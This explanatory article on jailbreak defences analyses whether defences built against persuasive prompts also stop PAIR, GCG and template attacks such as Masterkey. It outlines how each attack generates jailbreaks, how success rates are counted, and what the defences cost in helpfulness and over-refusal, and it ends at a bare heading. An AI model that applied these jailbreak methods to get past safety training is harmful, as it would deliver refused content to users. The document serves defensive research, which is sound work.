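# Do defences against persuasive jailbreak prompts also stop other jailbreaks, such as PAIR and Masterkey?

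## Attack families and what it means for a defence to transfer

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. Designers usually develop a defence by studying how a particular attack works, or by training on examples of it, and then measure how often that attack still succeeds. Further tests are needed to show whether the defence also stops other kinds of attack. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) built three defences against prompts that use ordinary human persuasion, and reported in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* that these defences also stopped several attacks that work quite differently.

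Safety training comes late in a chatbot's development. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it objectionable. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, so that it answers ordinary questions and declines harmful ones. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that public chatbots will not produce certain obviously inappropriate material when a user asks for it directly. A plain request is a harmful request made directly, with no jailbreak text around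 it. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2023, blocked all 42 plain requests in Zeng and colleagues' first experiment. But fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to refuse, and that likelihood depends on the wording, so the same request in other words may get an answer.

### How the attacks produce their prompts

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks produced by the same kind of procedure. Five procedures matter most for the claim about transfer. They form four families, because two of them start from hand-written templates that circulated online. The target model is the model under attack, with or without a defence.

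Persuasive adversarial prompts, or PAPs, are harmful requests reworded with a persuasion technique that people use on one another. Zeng and colleagues drew on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to compile 40 such techniques, grouped under 13 broader strategies. The techniques range from logical appeal and expert endorsement to threats and false promises. Each has a name, a definition and a harmless example about getting someone to quit smoking. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on between 100 and 230 examples, each pairing a plain request and a technique with a persuasive rewording. Given a new request and the name of a technique, the resulting paraphraser writes a PAP, which is a readable paragraph with no fixed format. Three annotators checked 240 of these prompts and found that about 93% applied the intended technique. Few used older tricks, with at most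 10% asking the model to adopt a persona and about 8% building an imaginary scene.

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), described in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), uses one language model to jailbreak another. An attacker model writes a candidate prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and score, then tries again. By default, PAIR runs 30 such conversations of up to three rounds each, so it uses at most 90 queries per request.

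PAIR's prompts depend on the instructions its attacker model receives, and these can overlap with persuasion techniques. In the July 2024 revision of their paper, Chao and colleagues base the instructions on logical appeal, authority endorsement and role-play. The first two are on the list of 40 persuasion techniques, and Zeng and colleagues found them among the most effective against GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues describe PAIR's output as often relying on an imaginary scene or a persona, but they were working from the 2023 version. A persuasion defence that stops PAIR has therefore generalised less than the two names suggest, and how much less depends on the version of PAIR.

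A jailbreak template is a reusable text, typically a fictional scenario or a role for the model to play, with a slot for the harmful question. People wrote the early ones by hand and shared them online. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) automated the writing of new ones by adapting fuzzing, a way of testing software with large numbers of altered inputs. GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of 77 hand-written templates. It picks one, has a language model alter it (for example, by rephrasing it or blending it with another), inserts a question and sends the result to the target model. It adds the templates that succeed to the pool and discards the rest. The work was a response to a defence that failed within a single family of attacks. An update to GPT-3.5 had blocked a template that worked on the earlier version, but a modest change to the template made it work again.

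Masterkey also rewrites templates, but with a model trained for the job. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, collected 85 known templates and had ChatGPT reword them to enlarge the set. They fine-tuned an open model, Vicuna-13B, to reword templates in the same way. In the last stage of training, they gave each rewritten template one point for every success across different prohibited questions and chatbots, so that the model learned to favour rewordings that work widely.

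The remaining attack, Zou and colleagues' Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request intact and appends a string of tokens chosen without regard to meaning, which usually looks like gibberish. GCG searches for a string that makes the model begin its reply with words of agreement, because a model that begins this way will probably carry on with the forbidden content. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker cannot improve the string through small continuous changes. Instead, GCG uses the model's gradients, which indicate how changes in the input would alter the probability of the desired opening, to pick out promising single-token swaps. It then computes that probability exactly for a batch of those swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

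These attacks differ in the access and computation they require. PAP, PAIR, GPTFuzzer and Masterkey only require sending prompts and reading replies, which any chatbot customer can do. GCG needs gradients, and therefore a copy of the model's weights. It also needs far more computation, which Chao and colleagues put at about 256,000 queries per request, compared with at most 90 for PAIR. To use GCG against a closed model such as GPT-4, an attacker must find a string using an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

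### How researchers count success

Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), which depends on a judge, the person, model or rule that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Judges use different criteria. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5. Yu and colleagues also counted answers that gave the forbidden content along with warnings. Deng and colleagues counted any attempt to answer the prohibited question, without checking that the answer was correct. The choice of judge can reverse which of two attacks appears stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks on Llama-2, an open model from Meta. PAIR had an ASR of 60% and PAP 0% under one automated judge, but PAIR had 8% and PAP 22% under another.

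The denominator matters as much as the judge. There are two common versions:

- ASR per attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts
- ASR per request = requests with at least one successful attempt ÷ all requests

The per-request figure grows with the number of attempts the attacker may make. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that works on 1% of attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The formula is only a rough guide for an attack like PAIR, because its later attempts build on earlier ones.

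Real data show the same gap. Yu and colleagues put 100 harmful questions to Llama-2 inside each of their 77 hand-written templates, for a total of 7,700 replies. At least one template worked on 54 of the questions, so the ASR per request was 54%. On average, though, only 0.96 of the 77 templates worked on a given question, so the ASR per attempt was about 1.2%. The best single template worked on 20% of the questions.

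Masterkey's best-known result comes from Deng and colleagues, who report that 21.58% of queries with its prompts succeeded, against 7.33% with existing templates, averaged over four chatbots of 2023. The improvement differed between chatbots. On those running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Masterkey roughly doubled the success rate, from 21% to 44% and from 7% to 14% respectively. On Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, the existing templates had almost never worked (under 1%), and Masterkey reached about 14% on each. Counting prompts rather than queries, 26.05% of those Masterkey generated succeeded at least once.

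These numbers are not comparable with the headline result for PAPs, an ASR of 92% on GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues count success per request. Each trial in their main experiment runs through all 40 persuasion techniques, and an attack counts as a failure only after ten trials, so they may try up to 400 versions of a request. Masterkey's 14% on GPT-4 is the success rate of a single query. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this sort of comparison to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. They argue that studies of jailbreaks often make such comparisons, though no reader of a clinical trial would accept them.

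Repetition can also lower an ASR if a prompt has to succeed every time to count. *The Great Pretender* (2026) defines ASR by the number of repeat evaluations a prompt must pass, and notes that raising this number from one to ten can cut the rate sharply because it removes prompts that worked by luck. A prompt that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten.

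### Two meanings of "transfer" and two of "adaptive"

Most papers on jailbreaks use "transfer" to mean attack transfer, where a prompt found against one model also works on another. Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack direct if the attacker built it on the target itself, and a transfer attack if the attacker built it on a different model. Success rates vary widely between pairs of models. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR prompts that had broken GPT-4 also broke Vicuna 71% of the time, but Llama-2 only 2% of the time. GCG strings found on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 57% of the time and on GPT-4 4% of the time.

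A defence transfers if it also protects the same model against an attack family that it was not designed for or trained on. A fair test needs a held-out family, which the designers used only for testing.

The two kinds of transfer are hard to separate when a test replays attacks, reusing prompts found against one system, unchanged, against a defended one. Zeng and colleagues had no access to the weights of OpenAI's models, so they replayed GCG prompts from open models. If such a prompt fails against a defended GPT-4, the defence may have stopped it, or the prompt may never have worked on GPT-4. Distinguishing these cases requires running the same prompt without the defence.

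The term "adaptive" causes a similar confusion. Zeng and colleagues call their defences adaptive because they designed them with knowledge of PAPs. One is an instruction telling the model to resist persuasion, and the other two summarise each prompt before the target model sees it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or optimises with the defence in place. A defence can therefore be called adaptive without having been tested against an adaptive attack. Replaying existing prompts does not count as such a test, because they were developed against a different system.

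### A table for defence transfer

The question can be set out as a table, with a row for each kind of prompt that a defence was built on and a column for each attack used to test it.

| Built on ↓ / tested on → | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Templates (GPTFuzzer, Masterkey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | same family | transfer, with overlap | transfer | transfer |
| PAIR | transfer, with overlap | same family | transfer | transfer, with overlap |
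| GCG | transfer | transfer | same family | transfer |
| Templates | transfer | transfer, with overlap | transfer | same family |
| Plain requests only | transfer | transfer | transfer | transfer |

Cells marked "same family" show whether a defence stops the kind of attack it was designed to stop. The other cells provide evidence of transfer, but that evidence is weaker where the two families share techniques. A claim of general robustness requires good results across a whole row, not just in one cell outside the defence's own family. The three defences against persuasion all belong in the top row.

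Training a model against one attack and testing it on others predates jailbreaks. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), researchers trained image classifiers to withstand one type of image distortion at a time, then tested them against 32 attacks of five types. Robustness to one type did not always bring robustness to another, and sometimes it made the classifier more vulnerable, so transfer can be negative as well as positive. Training against elastic deformations, which warp the image, transferred especially badly.

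A recent experiment with language models had much better results. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) is a defence that learns to rescale a few of a model's attention heads, the internal components that relate tokens to one another. The paper compares a version trained on three kinds of harmful prompt together (plain requests, hand-written templates and GCG) with versions trained on each kind alone. The version trained on all three rejected 96.58% of attacks on average, compared with 96.44% for plain requests alone, 97.18% for GCG alone and 98.32% for templates alone. The plain-request version is the most relevant to transfer because its harmful training examples contained neither templates nor optimised strings. However, an average over attacks can hide poor performance against one of them.

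To compare cells, one needs a number that allows for how strong each attack was to begin with. The natural choice is the relative reduction:

relative reduction = (ASR without defence − ASR with defence) ÷ ASR without defence

Relative reductions in ASR allow a fairer comparison between defences than percentage points do, because attacks have different success rates before any defence is applied. Zeng and colleagues tested a simple existing defence in which ChatGPT paraphrases each prompt before the target sees it. This lowered the ASR of PAPs on GPT-4 from 92% to 60%, a drop of 32 percentage points and a relative reduction of about 35%. GCG succeeded on only 16% of requests against undefended Llama-2, so a perfect defence could lower its ASR by only 16 points. That is half the drop from mediocre paraphrasing against PAPs on GPT-4, although the relative reduction would be 100%.

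Relative reduction is undefined when an attack fails on every request before a defence is added, because the denominator is zero. This happened with the GCG prompts that Zeng and colleagues replayed on GPT-4, which succeeded on none of the 50 requests. A defence that did nothing would also have produced 0% afterwards, so the cell should stay blank rather than count as a success for the defence. Relative reductions from baselines just above zero are not much more reliable. In the same experiments, PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests on the Claude models, or two out of 50, so a "100% reduction" would rest on two changed outcomes.

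The ratio also depends on whether success is counted per attempt or per request. If a defence halves an attack's chance of success per attempt, from 10% to 5%, the relative reduction per attempt is 50%. If the attacker has 90 independent attempts at each request, the same defence lowers the ASR per request from 99.99% to about 99%, a relative reduction of roughly 1%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so cells that use different counting rules cannot be compared.

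The table does not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused every prompt would score 100% wherever the ratio is defined, so tests of transfer also need to measure over-refusal. In the *AttentionSwitch* experiments, the over-refusal rate stayed between 10% and 11.5% whichever harmful prompts the developers trained on, so the versions trained on a single kind did not get their results by refusing many more harmless requests.

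## How the three defences against persuasive prompts work

Zeng and colleagues built new defences because the existing ones did poorly against persuasion. Over ten trials, PAPs obtained harmful answers to 92% of the 50 test requests on Llama-2 7B, 94% on GPT-3.5 and 92% on GPT-4. Of the seven existing defences they then tried on the same prompts, paraphrasing worked best on GPT-4, but it still left an attack success rate of 60%. PAIR had reached only 54% on GPT-4 with no defence, although it had fewer attempts per request than PAPs.

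### Why the earlier defences fell short

Many defences of the time look for text that does not read like ordinary language. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the tokens it reads. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token | preceding tokens))

If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. GCG strings usually score far higher than normal prose. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) built a filter that rejects any prompt above a cut-off. They set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that is also the source of Zeng and colleagues' 50. The filter caught nearly every GCG prompt, but it also flagged about 6% of harmless instructions, or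 9% in a version that checks ten tokens at a time. Every plain harmful request passed because of where the cut-off lay, and other harmful prompts can also pass if their wording is ordinary.

A PAP is a fluent paragraph, so a perplexity filter has nothing to flag. Zeng and colleagues left perplexity filters out of their tests for this reason, and later work on other fluent prompts supports that decision. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) applied a perplexity filter to 100 readable jailbreaks, such as role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, mostly from public sources. They tried five cut-offs with each of six models, and the filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a related problem, malicious instructions hidden in material that a model retrieves, such as emails. It reports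 that perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text.

Randomly altering the prompt did not help much either. Three of the seven defences are versions of SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and compares the resulting answers. A few wrong characters can stop a GCG string from working, but an emotional appeal keeps its meaning despite typing errors. All three versions left the ASR of PAPs at 92% on Llama-2 and lowered it by between 6 and 12 percentage points on GPT-4. A similar defence that deletes random tokens lowered it by 10 to 12 points across the three models. The remaining detector, which uses a model to check whether an answer is harmful, lowered it by 32 points on Llama-2 but only 4 on GPT-4.

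Paraphrasing and retokenising were the two strongest of the older defences. Jain and colleagues had tested both as ways of breaking a GCG string without first detecting it. A paraphrase is unlikely to reproduce a string of gibberish exactly. Retokenising keeps the words but splits them into smaller tokens, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This breaks up the combination of tokens that the attack depends on.

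Persuasion does not depend on particular tokens, so a good paraphrase preserves it. One of Zeng and colleagues' example PAPs contains a long appeal about the suffering that homemade explosives cause, followed by a question about the chemistry. ChatGPT's paraphrase replaced many of the words with synonyms but kept the entire appeal, and GPT-4 answered it. GPT-4 also answered when the original prompt was retokenised.

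Both defences worked better on Llama-2 than on the GPT models. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the GPT models are better at understanding altered text. If so, some of the protection on Llama-2 may have come from the model failing to understand the attacks. Jain and colleagues saw this happen with Vicuna, which answered a heavily retokenised attack by saying it was not sure what the user was asking. This kind of protection will probably weaken as models improve.

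### The system prompt

The simplest of the three new defences is one sentence in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's messages. After the usual words about being a helpful assistant, it continues, "you are not easily persuaded, and you know what is right and wrong". The user's prompt reaches the target model unchanged, and the developer doesn't need to run or train a second model.

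With this sentence in place, the attack success rate of persuasive adversarial prompts was 30% on Llama-2, 12% on GPT-3.5 and 38% on GPT-4. It is not obvious why the sentence helped GPT-3.5 so much more than GPT-4.

The sentence mentions no persuasion technique or forbidden topic, so it can only make the target more cautious. The target must still recognise that the prompt is manipulative and that the request behind it is harmful. In the explosives example, GPT-4 normally refuses the plain request with a short stock reply. With the new system prompt, it answered the PAP with a longer, sympathetic explanation of why it could not go into detail. This response was safe, but Zeng and colleagues note that the defence did not seem to have triggered GPT-4's ordinary refusal.

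### The base summariser

In the second defence, GPT-4 summarises the core question in the user's prompt, and the target model receives only the summary. The instruction to GPT-4 does not mention persuasion, harm or jailbreaks, so GPT-4 summarises every prompt in the same way, harmless or not.

With this defence, the attack success rate of persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs) fell to 22% on Llama-2, 42% on GPT-3.5 and 46% on GPT-4. On both GPT models, it was less effective than the one-sentence system prompt, even though it requires an extra call to GPT-4 for every message.

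A likely reason is that a PAP often softens the question as well as surrounding it with persuasion. The explosives prompt is worded as a request for a high-level description of some chemical reactions. An accurate summary would be a mild chemistry question, which a target might well answer. The base summariser removes the emotional appeal but is unlikely to restore the attacker's blunter original request.

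### The tuned summariser

Zeng and colleagues' third defence trains a summariser to recover the plain request behind a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 examples. In half of these, the input is a PAP and the correct output is the plain request from which the attack model produced it. Each example comes with an instruction to remove any persuasive context and keep the original intent. Like the base version, the tuned summariser rewrites each incoming prompt and passes the result to the target model.

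The tuned summariser shortened the explosives prompt to a one-line request for how to make a homemade explosive, and GPT-4 refused it with its stock reply. Across the 50 test requests, the ASR of PAPs fell to 2% on Llama-2 (one successful request), 4% on GPT-3.5 (two) and 2% on GPT-4 (one).

The other 50 training examples are harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training chatbots. They teach the summariser that many prompts have no hidden request to recover. Without them, the correct output in every training example would be a harmful request, and the summariser would learn to produce one whatever it received. It might turn a traveller's question about packing a suitcase into one about smuggling. The target would then refuse every prompt, including the harmless ones, and the defence would look excellent if measured by ASR alone.

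The tuned summariser was tested under favourable conditions. The 50 PAPs used to tune it came from a pool of 230 successful ones, and Zeng and colleagues had used the same pool to train the paraphraser that wrote the test prompts. The test requests came from a different set, but the summariser had been trained on the same style of persuasion. Zeng and colleagues describe this set-up as one in which the defender knows the distribution of PAPs. They also reused the test prompts from their earlier attack experiment, so the attack was not adaptive.

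This table gives Zeng and colleagues' results on PAPs, with the two strongest older defences for comparison. The last column measures helpfulness on harmless questions (higher is better).

| Defence | Llama-2 ASR | GPT-3.5 ASR | GPT-4 ASR | MT-Bench score, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Retokenise | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
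| System prompt | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Base summariser | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Tuned summariser | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

With 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the smaller gaps mean little. On Llama-2, for example, the base summariser beat retokenising by a single request. The tuned summariser's 2% ASR is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% (95% confidence interval), but its advantage over the other defences is far too large to be due to sampling. On GPT-4, the tuned summariser cut ASR by about 98% in relative terms, compared with 59% for the system prompt, 50% for the base summariser and 35% for paraphrasing.

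### Why summarising can help

A summariser does not have to decide whether a prompt is an attack. It only has to turn the prompt into something that the target already refuses. Three quantities determine how well this works:

- r is the rate at which the summary recovers the plain request.
- c(plain) is the rate at which the target complies with plain requests.
- c(wrapped) is the rate at which it complies when the persuasion survives the summary.

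For a single prompt, the chance of a successful attack is then:

ASR = r × c(plain) + (1 − r) × c(wrapped)

As an invented example, suppose the summariser recovers the plain request 95% of the time, and the target complies with 1% of plain requests and 50% of persuasive ones. The first term is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and the second is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. They add up to an ASR of about 3.5%, compared with 50% without the summariser.

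The summariser fails to remove the persuasion from one prompt in twenty, and these prompts account for nearly three quarters of the remaining successful attacks. Raising r from 0.95 to 0.99 would cut the ASR to about 1.5%. If the target refused every plain request but r stayed at 0.95, the ASR would fall only to 2.5%. This fits the difference between Zeng and colleagues' two summarisers, since training on pairs should raise r and doesn't change the target. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) offers some independent support. It compares a defence that scores the parts of a prompt by their relevance to the user's intent with a version that assigns the scores at random, and finds that more precise extraction of intent is associated with better defence.

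The formula gives an ASR per attempt, while the table of results gives ASRs per request. With 40 independent prompts for each request, a 3.5% chance of success per prompt would become a 75% chance per request, so the invented values don't estimate how the tuned summariser performed.

c(wrapped) has to be the compliance rate for the prompts that the summariser failed to strip, and these may not be typical. If the prompts that are hardest to summarise are also the most persuasive, using the average for all PAPs will make the defence look better than it is.

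### When the target complies with plain requests

This defence depends on the target's existing safety training. Even a perfect summariser (r = 1) only brings the ASR to c(plain), the rate at which the target complies with plain requests. If a target complies with 90% of plain requests and 95% of persuasive ones, a summariser with r = 0.95 lowers the ASR only from 95% to about 90%.

Jain and colleagues found this when they tested paraphrasing against GCG on three small open models. In GCG, a gibberish string takes the place of the persuasion, and the paraphraser recovers the plain request by dropping the string.

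| Target | GCG, no defence | GCG, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing returned the ASR almost exactly to the rate for plain requests. Solving the formula for Guanaco gives an r of about 97%. Paraphrasing worked equally well for both models, but Vicuna's ASR ended at 5% and Guanaco's at 33% because Guanaco answered far more plain requests. Alpaca answered nearly all of them, so removing the string barely lowered its ASR.

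Alpaca's 88% is slightly below its rate for plain requests, which the formula does not account for. Jain and colleagues explain that ChatGPT sometimes returned a refusal instead of paraphrasing a harmful prompt, so the target model had no harmful request to answer. A summariser built on a safety-trained model could give the same kind of extra protection, since the attack would have to get past two models.

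Summarising can even make matters worse. The formula can be rearranged as:

ASR = c(wrapped) − r × (c(wrapped) − c(plain))

If the target complies more readily with plain requests than with wrapped ones, the bracket is negative and a better summariser raises the ASR. This can happen when an attack suits one model and not another. Jain and colleagues found that Falcon, another open model, answered 78% of plain requests but only 70% of the same requests with a GCG string they had optimised on other models. A perfect summariser would have removed the string and raised the ASR from 70% to 78%.

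None of this was a serious concern for the GPT models in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, which were good at refusing direct requests.

### What the defences cost harmless users

Zeng and colleagues measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for comparing chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. The questions fall into eight categories of ten, including writing, mathematics, coding and extracting information from a text. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each of the 160 answers out of 10, and the score is the average. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 and human experts preferred the same answer in a pair about 85% of the time, excluding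 ties.

GPT-4 scored 8.97 with no defence and only slightly less, 8.85, with the system prompt. The base summariser lowered its score to 6.51 and the tuned summariser to 6.65. In Zheng and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, scored 6.39. By this measure, GPT-4 with either summariser was about as helpful as Vicuna-13B, which few developers would accept for a general-purpose chatbot.

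The drop is not surprising, because a summary that keeps only the core question discards everything else the user wrote. Suppose someone with kidney disease describes the condition, lists their medicines and asks which painkiller to take for a headache. If the summary keeps only the question about the painkiller, the target could answer it well and still give this user bad advice. Many MT-Bench questions have the same problem. A request to extract facts from a passage is useless without the passage, and the request to rewrite the blog post makes sense only alongside the earlier answer.

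If GPT-4 averaged 9 on questions whose summaries kept everything important and 3 on the rest, an overall score of 6.6 would mean that 40% of the summaries had lost something important. Both averages are invented for illustration, and Zeng and colleagues do not report separate scores for the two groups.

The tuned summariser's harmless training examples probably explain why it did so little better than the base version. Zeng and colleagues produced the target output for each Alpaca instruction by running it through the base summariser. The tuned model therefore learned to summarise harmless prompts much as the base model did, dropping context in the process. Longer or more careful summaries for these examples might have reduced that loss, and Zeng and colleagues suggest using more harmless examples.

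MT-Bench is also a poor test of one harm to users, over-refusal, because hardly anybody would mistake its questions for dangerous ones. The reasons people give for asking a sensitive question are often true. For example, a nurse might ask what dose of a medicine is dangerous and explain that she needs to recognise an overdose. If a summariser removes her explanation, the target receives only a question about dangerous doses, which it may refuse. The system prompt carries a similar risk, which the MT-Bench score of 8.85 does not rule out, because a model told not to be easily persuaded may discount an honest explanation along with a false one.

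Zeng and colleagues conclude that no single defence suits every model. For GPT-3.5, they recommend the system prompt over the tuned summariser because its ASR is low (12%) and it reduces helpfulness only slightly. However, the MT-Bench scores they cite are GPT-4's, so their reasoning depends on GPT-3.5 losing about as much helpfulness as GPT-4. The choice is harder for GPT-4 itself, because the system prompt preserves nearly all of the model's helpfulness but lets through 38% of requests, while the tuned summariser lets through 2% but lowers the MT-Bench score by about a quarter.

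Later designs try to avoid this choice by keeping the original prompt. *CCFC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sends the target model the core question alone and, separately, the full prompt with the core question repeated before and after it. If either attempt produces a refusal or a harmful answer, the system refuses. Otherwise, the user receives the answer to the full prompt.

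## Tests of these defences on PAIR, GCG and Masterkey

Zeng and colleagues also tested PAIR and GCG against their three defences, using the same 50 requests and three models as for persuasive prompts. Their claim that the defences transfer is based only on these results and a separate experiment on jailbreak templates. This table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded at least once.

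| Attack | Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 30% | 42% | 54% |
| PAIR | System prompt | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| PAIR | Base summariser | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| PAIR | Tuned summariser | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| GCG | None | 16% | 86% | 0% |
| GCG | System prompt | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | Base summariser | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| GCG | Tuned summariser | 2% | 8% | 0% |

The defences lowered every success rate that was above zero, some by a very large amount. The system prompt cut GCG's successes on GPT-3.5 from 43 requests to none, and the tuned summariser cut PAIR's on GPT-4 from 27 to three. The GCG results on GPT-4 are uninformative, because the strings failed on all 50 requests even without a defence. (Zeng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added protections after GCG became public.) That leaves five useful comparisons for each defence, three with PAIR and two with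 GCG.

The relative reductions are below, with persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs) included for comparison.

| Defence | Attack | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | PAP | 67% | 87% | 59% |
| System prompt | PAIR | 53% | 100% | 74% |
| System prompt | GCG | 75% | 100% | – |
| Base summariser | PAP | 76% | 55% | 50% |
| Base summariser | PAIR | 87% | 81% | 63% |
| Base summariser | GCG | 100% | 91% | – |
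| Tuned summariser | PAP | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Tuned summariser | PAIR | 100% | 86% | 89% |
| Tuned summariser | GCG | 88% | 91% | – |

By this measure, the defences transfer well. The tuned summariser cut the ASR by about 86% or more in all five comparisons. The weakest transfer result was the system prompt's 53% reduction against PAIR on Llama-2.

The three attacks had different budgets, so the PAP rows allow only a rough comparison. PAIR ran 40 conversations of up to three rounds each, for a maximum of 120 queries per request. PAPs had ten trials, each using 40 techniques. With three trials, which is closer to PAIR's budget, and no defences, PAPs succeeded on 68% of requests on Llama-2, 86% on GPT-3.5 and 88% on GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues give results with defences only for ten trials.

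For GCG, they optimised strings jointly on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2, in three runs of 500 steps, and also tried joining the resulting strings end to end. Their description suggests that they appended the same few strings to all 50 requests. If so, the GCG rows come from about three strings, and three other strings might have given noticeably different results.

### What the training on persuasion added

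The base summariser is a partial control because it had no training on PAPs. It reduced the success of PAIR and GCG more than that of PAPs in all five comparisons.

Training the summariser on PAPs made it much better at stopping them. Compared with the base version, the tuned summariser stopped 10 more requests on Llama-2, 19 more on GPT-3.5 and 22 more on GPT-4. Against PAIR, it stopped 2, 1 and 7 more on the same models. Against GCG, it did no better, letting through one more request than the base version on Llama-2 and the same number on GPT-3.5.

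So most of the transfer seems to come from summarising, and little from what the tuned version learned about persuasion. This is expected for GCG, since any sensible summary will drop the gibberish GCG adds, as ordinary paraphrasing did in Jain and colleagues' tests. However, the base summariser is GPT-4 and the tuned one is a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning might have done worse than GPT-4, in which case the fine-tuning contributed more than it appears to here.

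### Whether the system prompt works by resisting persuasion

On GPT-4, the system prompt telling the model that it is "not easily persuaded" reduced the success of PAIR by 74% and of PAPs by only 59%. If that wording worked by making the model resist persuasion, the prompt should have helped most against PAPs.

That gap could easily have arisen by chance, because the samples are small. Successful requests fell from 27 to seven for PAIR and from 46 to 19 for PAPs. The PAP figures also come from more attempts, which distorts the comparison because extra attempts shrink the relative reduction per request.

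A rough correction is possible with the earlier formula for K independent attempts, ASR = 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is small, this gives:

−ln(1 − ASR) ≈ K × p

If K is the same with and without the defence, it cancels out when one value is divided by the other, and the ratio estimates how far the defence lowered p. The left-hand side falls from 2.53 to 0.48 for PAPs on GPT-4, and from 0.78 to 0.15 for PAIR. Both are reductions of about 81%, so the difference between 74% and 59% disappears. The attempts are not independent, especially PAIR's, but the calculation shows that the number of attempts alone could account for the gap.

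The same correction gives mixed results on the other models. On Llama-2, the system prompt lowered the chance of success per attempt by about 86% for PAPs and 58% for PAIR, as we would expect if it made the model resist persuasion. On GPT-3.5, the reductions were about 95% for PAPs and 100% for PAIR. Across the three models, the results don't consistently show that the system prompt works better against PAPs than against PAIR.

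GCG's results are harder to explain by persuasion because its strings usually look like gibberish. On GPT-3.5, the defensive sentence eliminated all 43 of GCG's successes but left six of PAP's. Zeng and colleagues respond by broadening the idea of persuasion to cover every jailbreak, including gibberish. A simpler explanation is that the sentence makes the model more cautious about everything. Its last words, "you know what is right and wrong", have nothing to do with persuasion and could have this effect by themselves.

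### The missing control

A cautious system prompt that does not mention persuasion could have served as a control to help separate these explanations, but Zeng and colleagues report no such test. The easiest way to write one would be to delete the words about persuasion and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

If the shortened sentence reduced all three attacks as much as the original, the words about persuasion would have no effect. If it matched the original on PAIR and GCG but did worse on PAPs, those words would help against persuasion, and the protection against PAIR and GCG would come from general caution. If it did worse on all three, that would give real support to the idea that jailbreaks have something persuasive in common.

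The GCG test also needs a second control, an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the system prompt, such as one about the model's tone. GCG strings depend on exact tokens, and attackers optimise them with particular text around them, so any new text in the system prompt might stop some of them from working. If the irrelevant sentence also cut GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 86% to near zero, the original result would reflect the fragility of the strings and would not be evidence that the model's judgement had improved.

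Both controls would have needed only a change of wording and another run on the same 50 requests. Without them, the results support the claim that this sentence made all three attacks less effective, but not that resistance to persuasion was the reason.

### How much 50 requests can establish

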